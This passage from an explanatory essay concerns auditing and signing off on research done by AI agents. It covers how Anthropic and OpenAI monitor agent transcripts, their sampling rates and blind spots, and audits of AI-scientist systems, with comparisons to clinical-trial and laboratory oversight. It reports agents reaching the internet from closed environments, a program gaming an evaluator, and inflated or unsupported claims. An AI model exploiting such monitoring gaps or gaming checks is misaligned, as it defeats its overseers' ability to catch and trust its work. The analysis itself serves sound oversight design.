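| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 29 | 5% | 4% | Almost any single error |
| Sample weighted by risk | 29 | 16% | 12% | Errors in steps that looked safe |
| Every listed decision point | 40 | 80% | 60% | Bugs, and decisions missing from the list |
| Monitor's flags only | 30 | 50% | 38% | Anything the monitor doesn't look for |

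The ranking could change with different assumptions, and only the 5% figure follows from arithmetic alone. Medical researchers have compared full with reduced checking in actual trials, and those comparisons would be a better basis for choosing than invented rates.

### Why some of the reading should be random

Based on the table, random sampling seems not to be worthwhile for a reviewer who only wants to catch the decisive error. If she reads the 40 decision points and then 29 random steps from the remaining 540, the random steps raise her chance of catching the error from 60% to about 61%.

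The random steps test whether the list is complete. Suppose two of the 29 turn out to be decision points that the list left out. At that rate, about 37 of the 540 unlisted steps would be decision points, and the list of 40 would be only about half complete. The true number could be anywhere from about five to 130, but she would have good reason to distrust the 80%. If she finds none, the list could still be missing about 50, so a clean result from one project is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

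A monitor needs the same test. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 projects with a total of 11,600 steps. Its monitor flags 200 steps, and reviewers confirm faults in 50 of them. The laboratory knows that a quarter of the flags were right, but not whether it has found nearly all of the faults or a tenth of them. Reading more flags can't settle this, because the missing faults are in the steps that the monitor passed.

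So the laboratory has people read 600 random steps from the 11,400 without a flag, and they find three faults. That rate of 0.5% suggests about 57 missed faults in total, so the monitor's detection rate would be 50 out of 107, or 47%. Because the estimate depends on only three faults, the detection rate could plausibly be as low as 23% or as high as 81%. The check would take about 75 hours at roughly seven minutes per step, but the laboratory could spread the work over all 20 projects and use the result for later ones.

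Testing the monitor with planted faults would take less work than reviewing a random sample of the steps it didn't flag. But planted faults only show whether the monitor catches the kinds of fault someone thought to plant, while the sample can include any kind of mistake the agents actually made.

### How much people read at Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that run the most agents already combine several of these methods. They review transcripts of their agents' internal work, but people read only a tiny part of those transcripts.

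Pistillo and colleagues, citing two Anthropic publications, report that monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform and that people read about 50 of them. That is one flagged transcript in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the platform must produce 50 to 100 million a week, and people read at most one in a million overall.

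*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report, describes a second stage that filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. These cases are not a random sample, which makes sense if the aim is to catch something bad. If researchers read 50 random transcripts a week instead, one particular bad transcript would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being read.

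Reading fifty random transcripts a week would be better for estimation, but the estimate would still be limited. If all 2,600 transcripts read in a year were clean, reviewers could estimate that the share of bad ones was below about 0.12%. In a stream of 50 million transcripts a week, that would still allow nearly 58,000 bad ones.

The monitors don't check everything either. They sample riskier traffic at higher rates, and a model does the first reading. According to a table reproduced by ai.rud.is, they check all extended reasoning from common agent software, 25% of the tool calls with a significant effect from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest.

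At a rate of 0.2%, the monitor sees one transcript in 500. It can catch behavior that recurs across many transcripts, but it will almost certainly miss something an agent does only once. If agents do the same thing in 500 transcripts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of those transcripts is in the sample.

These rates may be out of date. The risk report uses data up to 15 July, according to the technology news site Diario TI (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents.

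Anthropic can also search far more widely when it knows what it is looking for. After its agents had gained unintended internet access during tests, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses. This first stage picked out 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found all four incidents that the company already knew about, which is a useful but small test of the method. A scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, and the company had probably designed the search with the known incidents in mind.

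Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 OpenAI post that between one and ten in every 100,000 of the company's internal coding runs went on to human review. Both companies choose their own measures and publish them voluntarily, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI described a newer system on 29 October 2026. It uses cheap checks first and more expensive ones later, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* sets out four layers:

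1. Small classifiers, called activation probes, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
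4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

The first layer also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity it did not flag, because OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. This is the same check as the laboratory's 600 unflagged steps, except that a model reads the sample. It therefore reveals only the misses that the second layer flags. If both layers miss the same kind of problem, only a person who reads some of the unflagged activity is likely to find it.

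NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company's most advanced training runs and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the second layer. There the model checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and at each context compaction. It makes sense for a signer to check at compactions too, since agents can lose track of details there.

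In September, an agent in a training run reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. The system's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. A company needs this speed if it wants to stop an agent in the act, but the hospital researcher can finish her review any time before she signs.

### Misconduct is not the same as unsound research

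These monitors look for agents that misbehave. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's second layer searches for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. The main misalignment scenario in Anthropic's August report is about deliberate harm. It explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, according to thezvi's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The sub-agent that dropped 900 images made an honest mistake. It had permission to edit the folder and mentioned what it did, so a monitor for misconduct would be right to pass it. The same monitor would probably also pass an agent that tries 20 adaptations and reports the best one, since that agent may be following its instructions as it understands them. The researcher therefore learns very little from a clean report about whether her paper's conclusion is correct.

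The two overlap. Anthropic's list of dangerous scenarios includes agents that undermine safety research or deliberately do it poorly, which gives the company a reason to monitor research decisions. Monitors can also catch honest mistakes that look like misconduct. According to Diario TI, Google DeepMind had a prototype review about a million coding tasks and found that most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal rather than hostile intent. But a monitor looking for misconduct won't flag a mistake that looks like routine tidying.

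Much less is public about how the companies check the quality of their agents' research. Pistillo and colleagues count quality checks as part of review, along with monitoring for harmful behaviour, but note that the available data are mainly about monitoring.

A research group could use the same layered design with different questions. A simple program could flag every step that deletes files, changes the test data or computes a final score. A model could then assess whether each flagged step might affect the conclusion, and a person could read the steps the model didn't clear, plus a random few that the program and the model had passed. The program would flag the removal of the images because files were deleted, whatever the agent's reasons were.

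### Choosing the points in advance

All four ways of choosing steps use a finished record. The researcher could also decide, before the project starts, where the agents have to stop and ask her.

Nobody can usefully approve each of 580 steps. The agents would spend most of their time waiting, and the reviewer would soon start approving requests without reading them. It is better to require a human decision at a few defined points, chosen by how much is at stake, how hard the action is to undo and how unusual it is, and to let the agents carry on with everything else.

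In the pneumonia project, the obvious place for the agents to stop for her approval is before they open the test images. Once an agent has seen how a version scores on them, it can't go back to not knowing. Excluding patients and changing the measure of success are two other stopping points. If she approves these choices as they arise, she doesn't need to find them later among hundreds of steps, and she can catch a mistake before the agents build on it.

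Smaller decisions can wait for batch review. The agent might list every file it wants to exclude that week, with its reasons, for her to review in one sitting. A batch can show a pattern that is hard to see in single requests. Thirty requests to drop 30 images each may all seem reasonable, but a list of 900 exclusions, nearly all from the second hospital, would not.

The software has to enforce the stopping points where it can, for example by keeping the test images locked until she approves. But it can't easily recognise every command that removes patients from the data, so it may have to rely on the agent to ask before running one. A random sample of the steps between stopping points would show whether the agent is asking when it should.

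Her approval is also worth little if she simply accepts what the agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the figure alone doesn't measure the agents' influence. She could protect herself by writing down her own choice before she sees the agent's, as she would when checking a model's labels. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies test for this problem by planting flawed proposals and counting how many the human decision-makers override.

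Agents that do well at these points could earn more freedom, and the rule of three gives a rough idea of the evidence needed. If she has carefully checked 60 exclusions and all were sound, up to about 5% of the agent's exclusions could still be wrong. To lower that limit to 1%, she would need to check 300 and find them all sound. A single project may not produce that many, but a department could by pooling its records, provided the projects are similar and the agents still run on the same model.

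## Can a long project be divided into parts that can be signed?

If the hospital researcher can decide in advance where her agents have to stop and ask, she can also decide what they have to hand over. A two-page plan, or a single number with the evidence behind it, might be a bounded artifact that she could examine the way a radiologist examines a scan. Nobody can examine a record of 580 steps that way. She could then sign the project one part at a time.

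Under this proposal, the project has to produce four things:

- a plan that she fixes before anyone sees the data, with the question, the measure of success and the result that would count against the idea
- a result on test data that the agents use only once
- a clean rerun, in which someone runs the final code on a fresh machine with nothing but the submitted files
- a link from each claim in the paper to the code, log line or source that supports it

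### One claim, from the sentence to the images

Suppose the pneumonia paper claims that the adapted model detects 84% of pneumonia cases at the second hospital, compared with 78% for the original model. To check this, the researcher opens the following:

1. The claim list. The entry for this sentence points to a log line and a version of the code.
2. The log line. The test program loaded 3,100 images, 500 of them with pneumonia. The adapted model detected 420 cases and the original detected 390, which gives 84% and 78%.
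3. The code. This version runs the model that the paper describes and counts a detection as the paper defines it.
4. The list of data. The hospital supplied 4,000 images, so 900 are missing from the test.
5. The plan. It required two radiologists to label any unclear images, and it did not allow the agents to drop them.
6. The access record. The agents opened the test images once, after she had fixed the plan.

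The claim looks fine until she reaches the list of data. If the radiologists now label the 900 images and find 150 more cases, and the adapted model detects 60 of them, its detection rate falls to 480 out of 650, or 74%. She only had to compare the totals to find the problem, but the chain would have passed her review if it had ended at the log line.

A claim about earlier research needs a different chain, from the sentence to the reference to the passage that supports it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of claims with a complete chain, from soundness, the share of citations that support the claim. An agent can reach full coverage by attaching a real but irrelevant paper to every sentence.

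They also want to measure audit effort, the average time an expert needs to verify a claim. At ten minutes each, 43 numerical claims would take about seven hours to verify, compared with the 650 hours needed to read the Transect transcripts.

### Writing the evidence before the prose

*ScientistOne* (2026) describes a Google system that builds these chains during the research. In *Science One Framework*, Meng and Pfister (2026) set out its two requirements, that every claim has a recorded chain of evidence and that the chain supports the claim. They call the system an experimental prototype.

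The system retrieves its references from a scholarly database instead of a model's memory. Before the system writes the paper, a model drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that points, for example, to a line in the experimental log. Programs check the tags, a model looks for contradictions and exaggerations, and another pass corrects or removes the claims that failed. After writing the prose, the system compares each number with the tagged log line and has a model judge whether each cited paper's abstract supports the sentence that cites it.

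In 15 papers, the final check extracted 639 numerical claims and matched 627 (98.1%) to log entries. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80GB" in a description of the hardware. However, the check accepts differences of up to 5%, so a reported detection rate of 84% would match a log entry of 80%. The original model's rate was 78%, so the paper would report a difference of 6 points when the logged difference was 2.

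The system also strips the tags from the finished paper, so someone who receives only the PDF can't follow them. A signer should ask for the tagged version.

The researchers audited these 15 papers and 60 from four other systems. Each system attempted each of five tasks three times. The tasks involved designing algorithms for computer systems, such as one for sending data between clouds cheaply.

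| System | Scores that a rerun reproduced | Papers whose code broke the task's rules | References that do not exist | Papers whose method matched the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
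| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Some of the failures show why a rerun needs a fresh machine. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs depended on helper files that were missing from the submission. One program by AI Scientist v2 tuned its settings only when a certain system variable was absent, so it scored 26.26 during the project and 22.34 in the rerun.

In another AI Scientist v2 project, the submitted program scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39. The higher score was real, but it came from an experiment that removed part of the method. The model that wrote the paper had received scores from every stage of the project and used the better one. A link from the number to the program that produced it would have exposed the mismatch.

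The comparison probably favours ScientistOne, since its developers chose checks that match what they built it to guarantee and had to adapt the other systems to the tasks. They advise against comparing AI Scientist v2 with the others on rule-breaking or on the match between method and code, because adapting it affected both.

ScientistOne's clean record on rule-breaking is also doubtful. One task rewarded programs for rearranging a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. A ScientistOne program raised its score by putting values under the wrong column names, which the evaluator did not detect. Only one of five AI judges flagged this, and the audit required three to count a violation. The score still had a valid chain of evidence.

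Verified numbers did not guarantee a good paper either. An automated reviewer accepted six of ScientistOne's 15 papers and at most two from any other system. On one task, ScientistOne's three papers scored 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. The researchers blame rejections partly on exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which the system checks less thoroughly than numbers.

Other projects check the links afterwards. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, which compares a paper with its code by reading and running the code, but leaves finer claim-by-claim auditing to future work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) looks for misattributed numbers in agent-written papers. It could do so without rerunning any agent because the benchmark it used had released complete working folders and the papers' source files. A signer who wants to check claims later therefore needs the agents to keep everything.

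### Claims that drift and claims that nobody can check

Agents often revise a method after they have described it, so a correct link between a claim and its evidence may later become wrong. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that the project accepts as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. If the agent changes the method and updates the claim to match, there is no drift.

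The XCIENTIST system had to improve an existing traffic model's forecasts by adding a correction. The first version it produced replaced the model instead and performed worse. If the paper had attributed that score to a correction, its claim would not have matched what was tested. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the correction.

XCIENTIST uses contracts to try to prevent such mismatches. Before each stage, a contract specifies the inputs, the permitted changes and the files that the stage must produce. A separate validator inspects these before the project moves on, and a person could sign at the same points.

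In an audit of three projects, XCIENTIST's claim drift rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across projects and link types, compared with 10% to 100% for three other systems. But the measure counts both confirmed mismatches and claims the auditor could not check, and the claims that could not be checked account for most of the difference. The totals below pool the published counts. They can include a claim more than once, because its links to a source, code and an experiment are counted separately.

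| | XCIENTIST | Three other systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links audited | 362 | 344 |
| Confirmed mismatches | 3 (0.8%) | 14 (4.1%) |
| Links the auditor could not check | 26 (7.2%) | 172 (50%) |
| Mismatches including those from a wider search | 4 (1.1%) | 48 (14%) |

For the wider search, GPT-6 Astra looked again at the 198 links that the auditor had been unable to check. Of the 172 from the other systems, 113 were supported, 34 (about one in five) were mismatches, and 25 remained unclear. A signer who accepts claims with missing evidence because nobody has shown a mistake would be taking a considerable risk.

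These labels are also uncertain. When people reviewed 20 of the links, they kept 14 of the automated labels. In five of the other six cases, they recovered run records that the auditor had lacked and concluded that the claim was supported. Wang and colleagues note that the systems each made different claims and that the study can't show which part of XCIENTIST helped.

### Evidence that is in the record but hard to find

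An auditor can find the same facts more easily in some records than in others. This probably explains some of the results from Queen and colleagues, whose auditors looked for altered claims in three systems' reports.

The paper's own system, DiscoveryAgent, saves each request, the resulting report and the version of the code in a tree of checkpoints. Kosmos, another research system, left 50 separate bundles of notebooks, transcripts and files, and an ordinary coding agent left one large working folder. The strongest auditor had trouble with the records from Kosmos and the coding agent, and weaker auditors had more.

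In the Kosmos report, the researchers had raised the stated coverage of one colour band in the telescope data from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed. The true figure was not in the dataset summary, which only referred to another file that contained it.

In the coding agent's report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this. The evidence was in the record, but an auditor would have had to piece it together from separate experiments.

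An auditor can look up a wrong number, but has no sentence to trace when a warning has been deleted. The researcher could require every paper to include certain statements, such as how often the agents used the test data. She will then notice if a statement is missing, and can check it like any other claim if it is there.

The teams that built ScientistOne, XCIENTIST and DiscoveryAgent each tested their own system, using the kinds of evidence it is designed to keep. Queen and colleagues report holding the auditor's set-up fixed, but they also describe auditing DiscoveryAgent's record with its own audit agent and the other records with a coding agent. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in auditors. A test by an independent team that planted its own errors would provide better evidence.

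### Faults that lie between the parts

The researcher could check every claim in a paper, find good evidence for each, and still sign a false conclusion. According to *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, the most damaging failures often can't be traced to a single model or tool call.

For example, the pneumonia paper might report that the model detects 84% of cases and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy patients. Perhaps the 84% comes from a sensitive version that raises false alarms for 30% of healthy patients, and the 10% comes from a cautious version that detects only 65% of cases. Each figure has a correct link, but no version of the model achieves both. She would notice only if she compared the version numbers behind the two claims.

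Rasheed and colleagues discuss a case from an evaluation of the original AI Scientist. The agent aimed to reduce the resources needed for training without losing accuracy. Its new training schedule improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. The agent's paper still presented this as improved efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. Even if the accuracy figure could be traced perfectly to the log, it would not support the claim about efficiency.

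Small doubts about claims add up, just as small error rates per step do. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

A chain of evidence doesn't show whether a question was worth asking. David Africa thought the CRUX agent had missed the point of his paper, and better links between claims and evidence would not have changed that. The ScientistOne paper acknowledges that its audit doesn't cover scientific significance. A chain of evidence also doesn't show which alternatives the agent dropped, because the links start from the claims in the paper and the agent made no claim about what it left out.

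### What a fixed plan and a register would expose

A register of attempts lists every run, including failed runs and runs the paper doesn't mention. It covers different faults than a fixed plan does.

| Fault | Would a fixed plan expose it? | Would a register expose it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question was not worth asking | Only if an expert judges the plan | No |
| The agent skipped a method it had planned to try | Yes | Only alongside the plan |
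| The agent tried a method and left it out of the paper | Only if the method was in the plan | Yes |
| Nobody thought of a better alternative | Only if an expert judges the plan | No |
| The agent changed the measure after seeing the results | Yes | Partly |
| The paper combines results from different versions | No | Yes, if each entry names the version |

Checking the CRUX agent's work against its plan would have shown that it evaluated only one of the three methods it had planned to evaluate. The register would list the 20 adaptations of the pneumonia model, so the researcher would know to demand stronger evidence for the winning one.

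A large number of attempts can itself be a warning. The ScientistOne researchers let their system score more versions of its programs on the table task, and the share they flagged for gaming the score rose from roughly 0% with 100 versions to 50% with 200 and 70% with 500. These figures come from single runs, but a signer who saw 500 entries in a register would have reason to inspect the winning program closely.

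Agents shouldn't write the register themselves. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that current systems leave record-keeping to the agent's discretion and that the recorded history may not match what was run. The software that launches each run could add the entry automatically.

It could also enforce the plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts an experiment won't run unless the plan is identical to the committed copy. Any departure from the plan goes into a file that allows additions but no deletions. One part of the experiment failed repeatedly, so before the fifth attempt the researchers committed to treating it as missing if it failed again. It failed again, and they reported the gap.

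A plan also needs a date that someone else can confirm. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) includes a digital fingerprint of its plan, which lets a reader check that a copy is unchanged. But the researchers acknowledge that the date is recorded only in their private repository, with no independent timestamp. The hospital researcher could avoid this problem by sending a fingerprint of the plan to a colleague or a public registry before the agents start.

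The plan for an agent-run project should probably also name the model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template for experiments that study agents, in which researchers list the exact models, settings and full prompts. These details matter just as much when agents are the researchers, because a different model might make different choices under the same plan.

### What it costs exploratory work

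A fixed plan can force agents to continue with a bad idea. One of the CRUX agents dropped its first claim after an early test found no effect. Under a strict plan, it might have had to run every planned test of that claim before dropping it. Much of the value of early research is in learning which questions are worth planning for.

The usual compromise is to let agents explore one part of the data, then fix a plan and test it once on a sealed part. Testing on fewer cases makes the result less precise. With all 650 pneumonia cases in the test, a detection rate of 74% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. If the researcher reserves half the cases for exploration, the margin grows to 4.8 points. If the test then suggests a new idea, she needs new images to test it.

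In five machine-learning competitions, the ScientistOne researchers let their agent request scores on the sealed test data up to 16 times, although the official protocol allows only one submission. They disclose this and argue that it resembles real competitions, where people get feedback from a public leaderboard. But repeated scoring allows post-hoc selection, so a final score could be too high even if its chain of evidence is perfect.

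An astronomy project with DiscoveryAgent came closer to the compromise. An astronomer and the system tried 190 model configurations for identifying nearby galaxies over 16 rounds. They then retrained selected models and evaluated them on a separately constructed sample. Some galaxies were in both samples, but leaving them out did not change the ranking of the models. The researchers had also changed the cut-off for a nearby galaxy from a redshift of 0.03 to 0.05. They may have had a good reason, but a fixed plan would have let readers see whether they chose the new cut-off before or after seeing the results.

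If a project has no data left for a sealed test, the researcher can still sign a weaker claim. She could state that a model was the best of 190 configurations in exploratory work and that nobody has yet tested it on new data. She could check the number 190 in the register in a few minutes.

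## How do other professions sign off on long processes?

People in other professions already sign off on work that nobody can re-examine from start to finish. A clinical trial can run for years at more than a hundred hospitals. A toxicology study can end with thousands of measurements on animals that are no longer alive, and a large company can make millions of payments a year. Regulators and practitioners have had decades to work out what should happen before someone signs.

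### Clinical trials: comparing the data with the patient's record

In a clinical trial, doctors at several hospitals, called sites, treat patients according to a written protocol. Site staff copy results from the medical records onto forms, and the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, analyses them. A leading investigator or the sponsor's medical officer then signs the study report. In the standard wording, from the international guideline ICH E3, the signer states that they have read the report and believe it describes the trial and its results accurately.

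Monitors, rather than the signer, usually compare the forms with the medical records. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, describes monitors as people with no other part in the site's work. Their traditional method is source data verification, in which a monitor visits the hospital and checks entries on the form against the patient's record, one by one. Full verification covers every entry for every patient.

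When a trial monitor verifies a blood pressure reading, she confirms only that it was copied correctly, not that the nurse measured it correctly or that the trial used the right measure.

### Does more checking leave fewer problems?

Full verification is expensive, so researchers have tested experimentally whether trials need it. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the ADAMON study, which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to full or risk-based monitoring. Monitors verified everything at 104 sites and adjusted the amount of checking to the trial's risks at the other 109.

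In trials of intermediate risk, the lighter version worked like this:

- For every patient, the monitor confirmed that the person existed and had consented.
- The monitor verified other key data for at least 20% of patients, or at least 50% if the site had noticeable problems.
- For one patient, the monitor verified everything, to look for systematic errors.

In low-risk trials, each site had a single visit.

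Independent auditors then spent 523 working days examining the files of 1,618 patients, without knowing which kind of monitoring each site had received. They looked for major violations that nobody had corrected, such as an undated consent form or a patient who did not qualify for the trial.

At least one violation was found in 64.2% of patients at the fully monitored sites and 59.2% at the others, although monitors had spent 2.7 times as long at the fully monitored sites. After allowing for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues found that full monitoring had practically no effect. The confidence interval suggests that it could have lowered the share of patients with a violation by at most 8.2 percentage points.

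Checking a sample also gave a similar picture of how the sites were doing. Monitors reported problems in 62% of the patients whose data they examined under full monitoring and 64% under the lighter version.

The team had expected 5% to 10% of patients to have a violation, but the actual figure ranged from 18% to 99% depending on the trial. Many violations were formal. For example, 180 of the 292 problems with consent concerned the date next to the patient's signature, and the auditors found no sign that anyone had joined a trial without knowing it. Brosteanu and colleagues partly blamed protocols with unnecessarily complicated rules, which monitoring cannot fix.

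The team could compare monitors with auditors case by case only on consent. Monitors, auditors or both found a consent problem in 508 of 1,402 cases, and the monitors had reported 432 of these (85%). By the time of the audit, 298 of the 432 problems had disappeared, which the team attributes to the monitors' follow-up. But sites showed no consistent sign of making fewer mistakes with later patients, so monitoring seems to have corrected errors without preventing new ones.

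One result hints that the lighter version had a drawback. Trials must report serious adverse events, such as an unexpected hospital admission, within a set time. Of the events that sites did not report on time, they never reported 18% with full monitoring and 31% with the lighter version.

ADAMON also left out the riskiest trials, and every trial in it had some central data checks, so it doesn't show that sponsors can stop visiting sites. It also doesn't show whether the violations made any of the trials' conclusions wrong, which is what a signer most needs to know.

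### Two more experiments

A French study, OPTIMON, tested a similar idea. In their slides on the design, Chêne and Journot (2006) proposed that monitoring matched to risk would give similar quality in all but the riskiest studies. OPTIMON covered 22 studies and 83 sites, but 15 of them recruited too few people. According to Klatte, who led a systematic review of monitoring experiments, the final analysis included only 759 participants.

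The summary of that review, Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, combines the two studies. Patients at sites with risk-based monitoring were 1.03 times as likely to have a remaining major problem as patients at sites with full monitoring, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. The estimate is close to no difference, but the interval is wide. If 60% of patients had a problem under full monitoring, the interval would correspond to between 49% and 80% under risk-based monitoring. ADAMON alone gives a more precise estimate, and Cochrane rates the combined evidence as moderately certain.

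Researchers in START, a large HIV trial, randomly selected some sites for an annual visit from a monitor and compared them with sites that had no routine visits. All 196 sites had central checks of their data, and their own staff verified records twice a year. The researchers counted the major violations that each approach found, whereas ADAMON's researchers counted those that remained afterwards. Reviewers found major violations in 6.4% of participants at the sites with visits and 3.8% at the others.

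The visits therefore found more violations, but they cost about $2 million. If the two groups were equal in size, the visits revealed a violation in about 57 more of the 4,371 participants, or roughly $36,000 per additional participant. Cochrane reports that none of the violations missed without visits seriously affected patients' safety or the validity of the results. However, this was a single trial with strong central checks, and Cochrane considers the cost figure very uncertain.

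### How much does full verification correct?

Full verification changes few entries, which helps explain these results. In a study of six French trials, monitors verified either all the data or only key data, such as consent, eligibility and the main outcome. The two resulting databases differed in about 1.5% of the data. Klatte notes that someone checking the key data could have noticed and corrected other errors, so the true gap may be somewhat larger.

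*Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring* classifies errors by how they could be found. Of 53 errors in critical data, 21 (40%) could have been found only by comparing the data with the patient's record. Those 21 errors made up only 2.1% of the critical data. So verification against the record finds errors that other checks can't, but a monitor has to look at a great many correct entries to find them.

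Verifying data also takes time and skill. After the ICON6 cancer trial had recruited its 486 patients, monitors went back to verify the data for an application to market a drug. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports 594 days of visits and 3,253 queries, which are questions to the site that may or may not lead to a correction. In a separate quality check of 7,686 key data points, the trial's staff found 36 errors (0.47%), 30 of which concerned the reporting of serious adverse events.

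Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013) found that verification in a prostate cancer trial took an average of 51 minutes per participant (*Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*). One difficulty was that checkers needed background knowledge to interpret medical records, much as someone reading a single step of an agent's transcript needs to know what the surrounding steps were for.

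None of these figures is a detection rate. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* reviewed the literature on the accuracy of verification and found no absolute measure of it. The review argues that sponsors shouldn't reduce verification without knowing how many critical errors would then go unnoticed. This is a fair objection to relying on cheaper checks, but it also applies to full verification, since nobody knows how many errors monitors miss when they check everything. Brosteanu and colleagues cite two publications suggesting that corrections from verification barely change a trial's results.

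### Deciding where to look

When monitors can't visit every site often, they can use central statistical monitoring to choose which ones to visit. Analysts compare the sites' data and look for anything unusual, such as a hospital that reports far fewer side effects than the others. For *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (2015), Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues sent a senior monitor to 12 sites chosen from the statistics, and to nine that had low statistical scores but that local teams thought might have problems. The monitor had findings at 11 of the 12 sites and at two of the nine.

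The comparison is small, and Cochrane's combined estimate from this study and another is too imprecise to show that targeted visits find more. Even so, 36 of 37 British academic trial units surveyed in 2018 used central monitoring to guide, target or supplement their visits, according to *Monitoring in practice* (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2020).

International rules now take the same approach. Under EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of a standard that regulators share, sponsors should identify in advance what is critical to patients' safety and reliable results, and concentrate on that. Monitors can check a sample of the data against the records, and may need a larger sample if they find problems. Where relevant, the sponsor also sets limits beforehand. For example, it might decide that no more than 5% of patients should lack a final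 scan, and check for a systematic cause if more do.

The ICH E6(R3) guideline separates monitoring from auditing. Monitors check the trial while it runs, and auditors, who must be independent of the trial, assess whether its procedures are adequate. The main part of the guideline took effect in the EU in July 2025, and a second annex will follow in January 2027. *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (Galio, 2026) dates the final US version to September 2025.

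### Laboratory studies: inspecting the work as it happens

Companies that want to sell a pesticide or test a new drug on people usually have to study its toxicity in animals first. These studies follow rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). The US Food and Drug Administration introduced its version in the late 1970s, after inspectors found careless and fabricated work at testing laboratories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has similar principles.

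Each study has one study director, a scientist with overall responsibility from the protocol to the final report. Under the OECD principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), the study director signs the report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data, and states how far the study complied with GLP. Technicians may have done nearly all of the dosing and measuring. They date and sign or initial each entry, and if they correct one, they must leave the original readable and give a reason.

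A quality assurance unit checks the work. Its members take no part in the study they inspect, and report to the laboratory's management as well as to the study director. They read the protocol and identify critical phases, such as preparing the dose, giving it to the animals and taking tissue samples. An inspector then watches some of these phases.

Watching the work matters because a record contains only what someone wrote down. If a technician gives an animal the wrong dose but records the correct one, the final report will match the raw data. An inspector in the room might notice the mistake, and the study director could still repeat the step or exclude the animal.

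When a laboratory repeats a procedure very often, the OECD lets inspectors check it from time to time instead of in each study, so they may never see the experimental work of some studies.

When the report is ready, the unit checks that it describes the methods correctly and that the results reflect the raw data. The unit then signs a separate statement listing the dates of its inspections and of its reports to management. Readers can see from this statement which parts of the study someone outside the team looked at.

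Neither signature means the study was a good way to answer the question. A study can comply with GLP throughout and still have too few animals to reveal a rare but serious harm.

### Company accounts: errors large enough to matter

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair "in all material respects". International auditing standards call an error material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. For a profitable company, a common starting point for the materiality threshold is 5% of pre-tax profit, or €1 million on a profit of €20 million. The auditor then plans the work around a lower figure, perhaps €700,000, because several smaller errors can add up to a material one.

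Materiality makes sampling practical. Suppose the accounts show that customers owe the company €35 million. An error of €700,000 would be 2% of that. The auditor can pick individual euros at random and examine the invoice each belongs to, so a €100,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be sampled as a €1,000 one. If about 150 invoices chosen this way all prove correct, then by the rule of three she can be 95% confident that the total is not overstated by €700,000 or more.

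The sample will probably miss a single false invoice for €1,000, but an error of that size doesn't affect her opinion.

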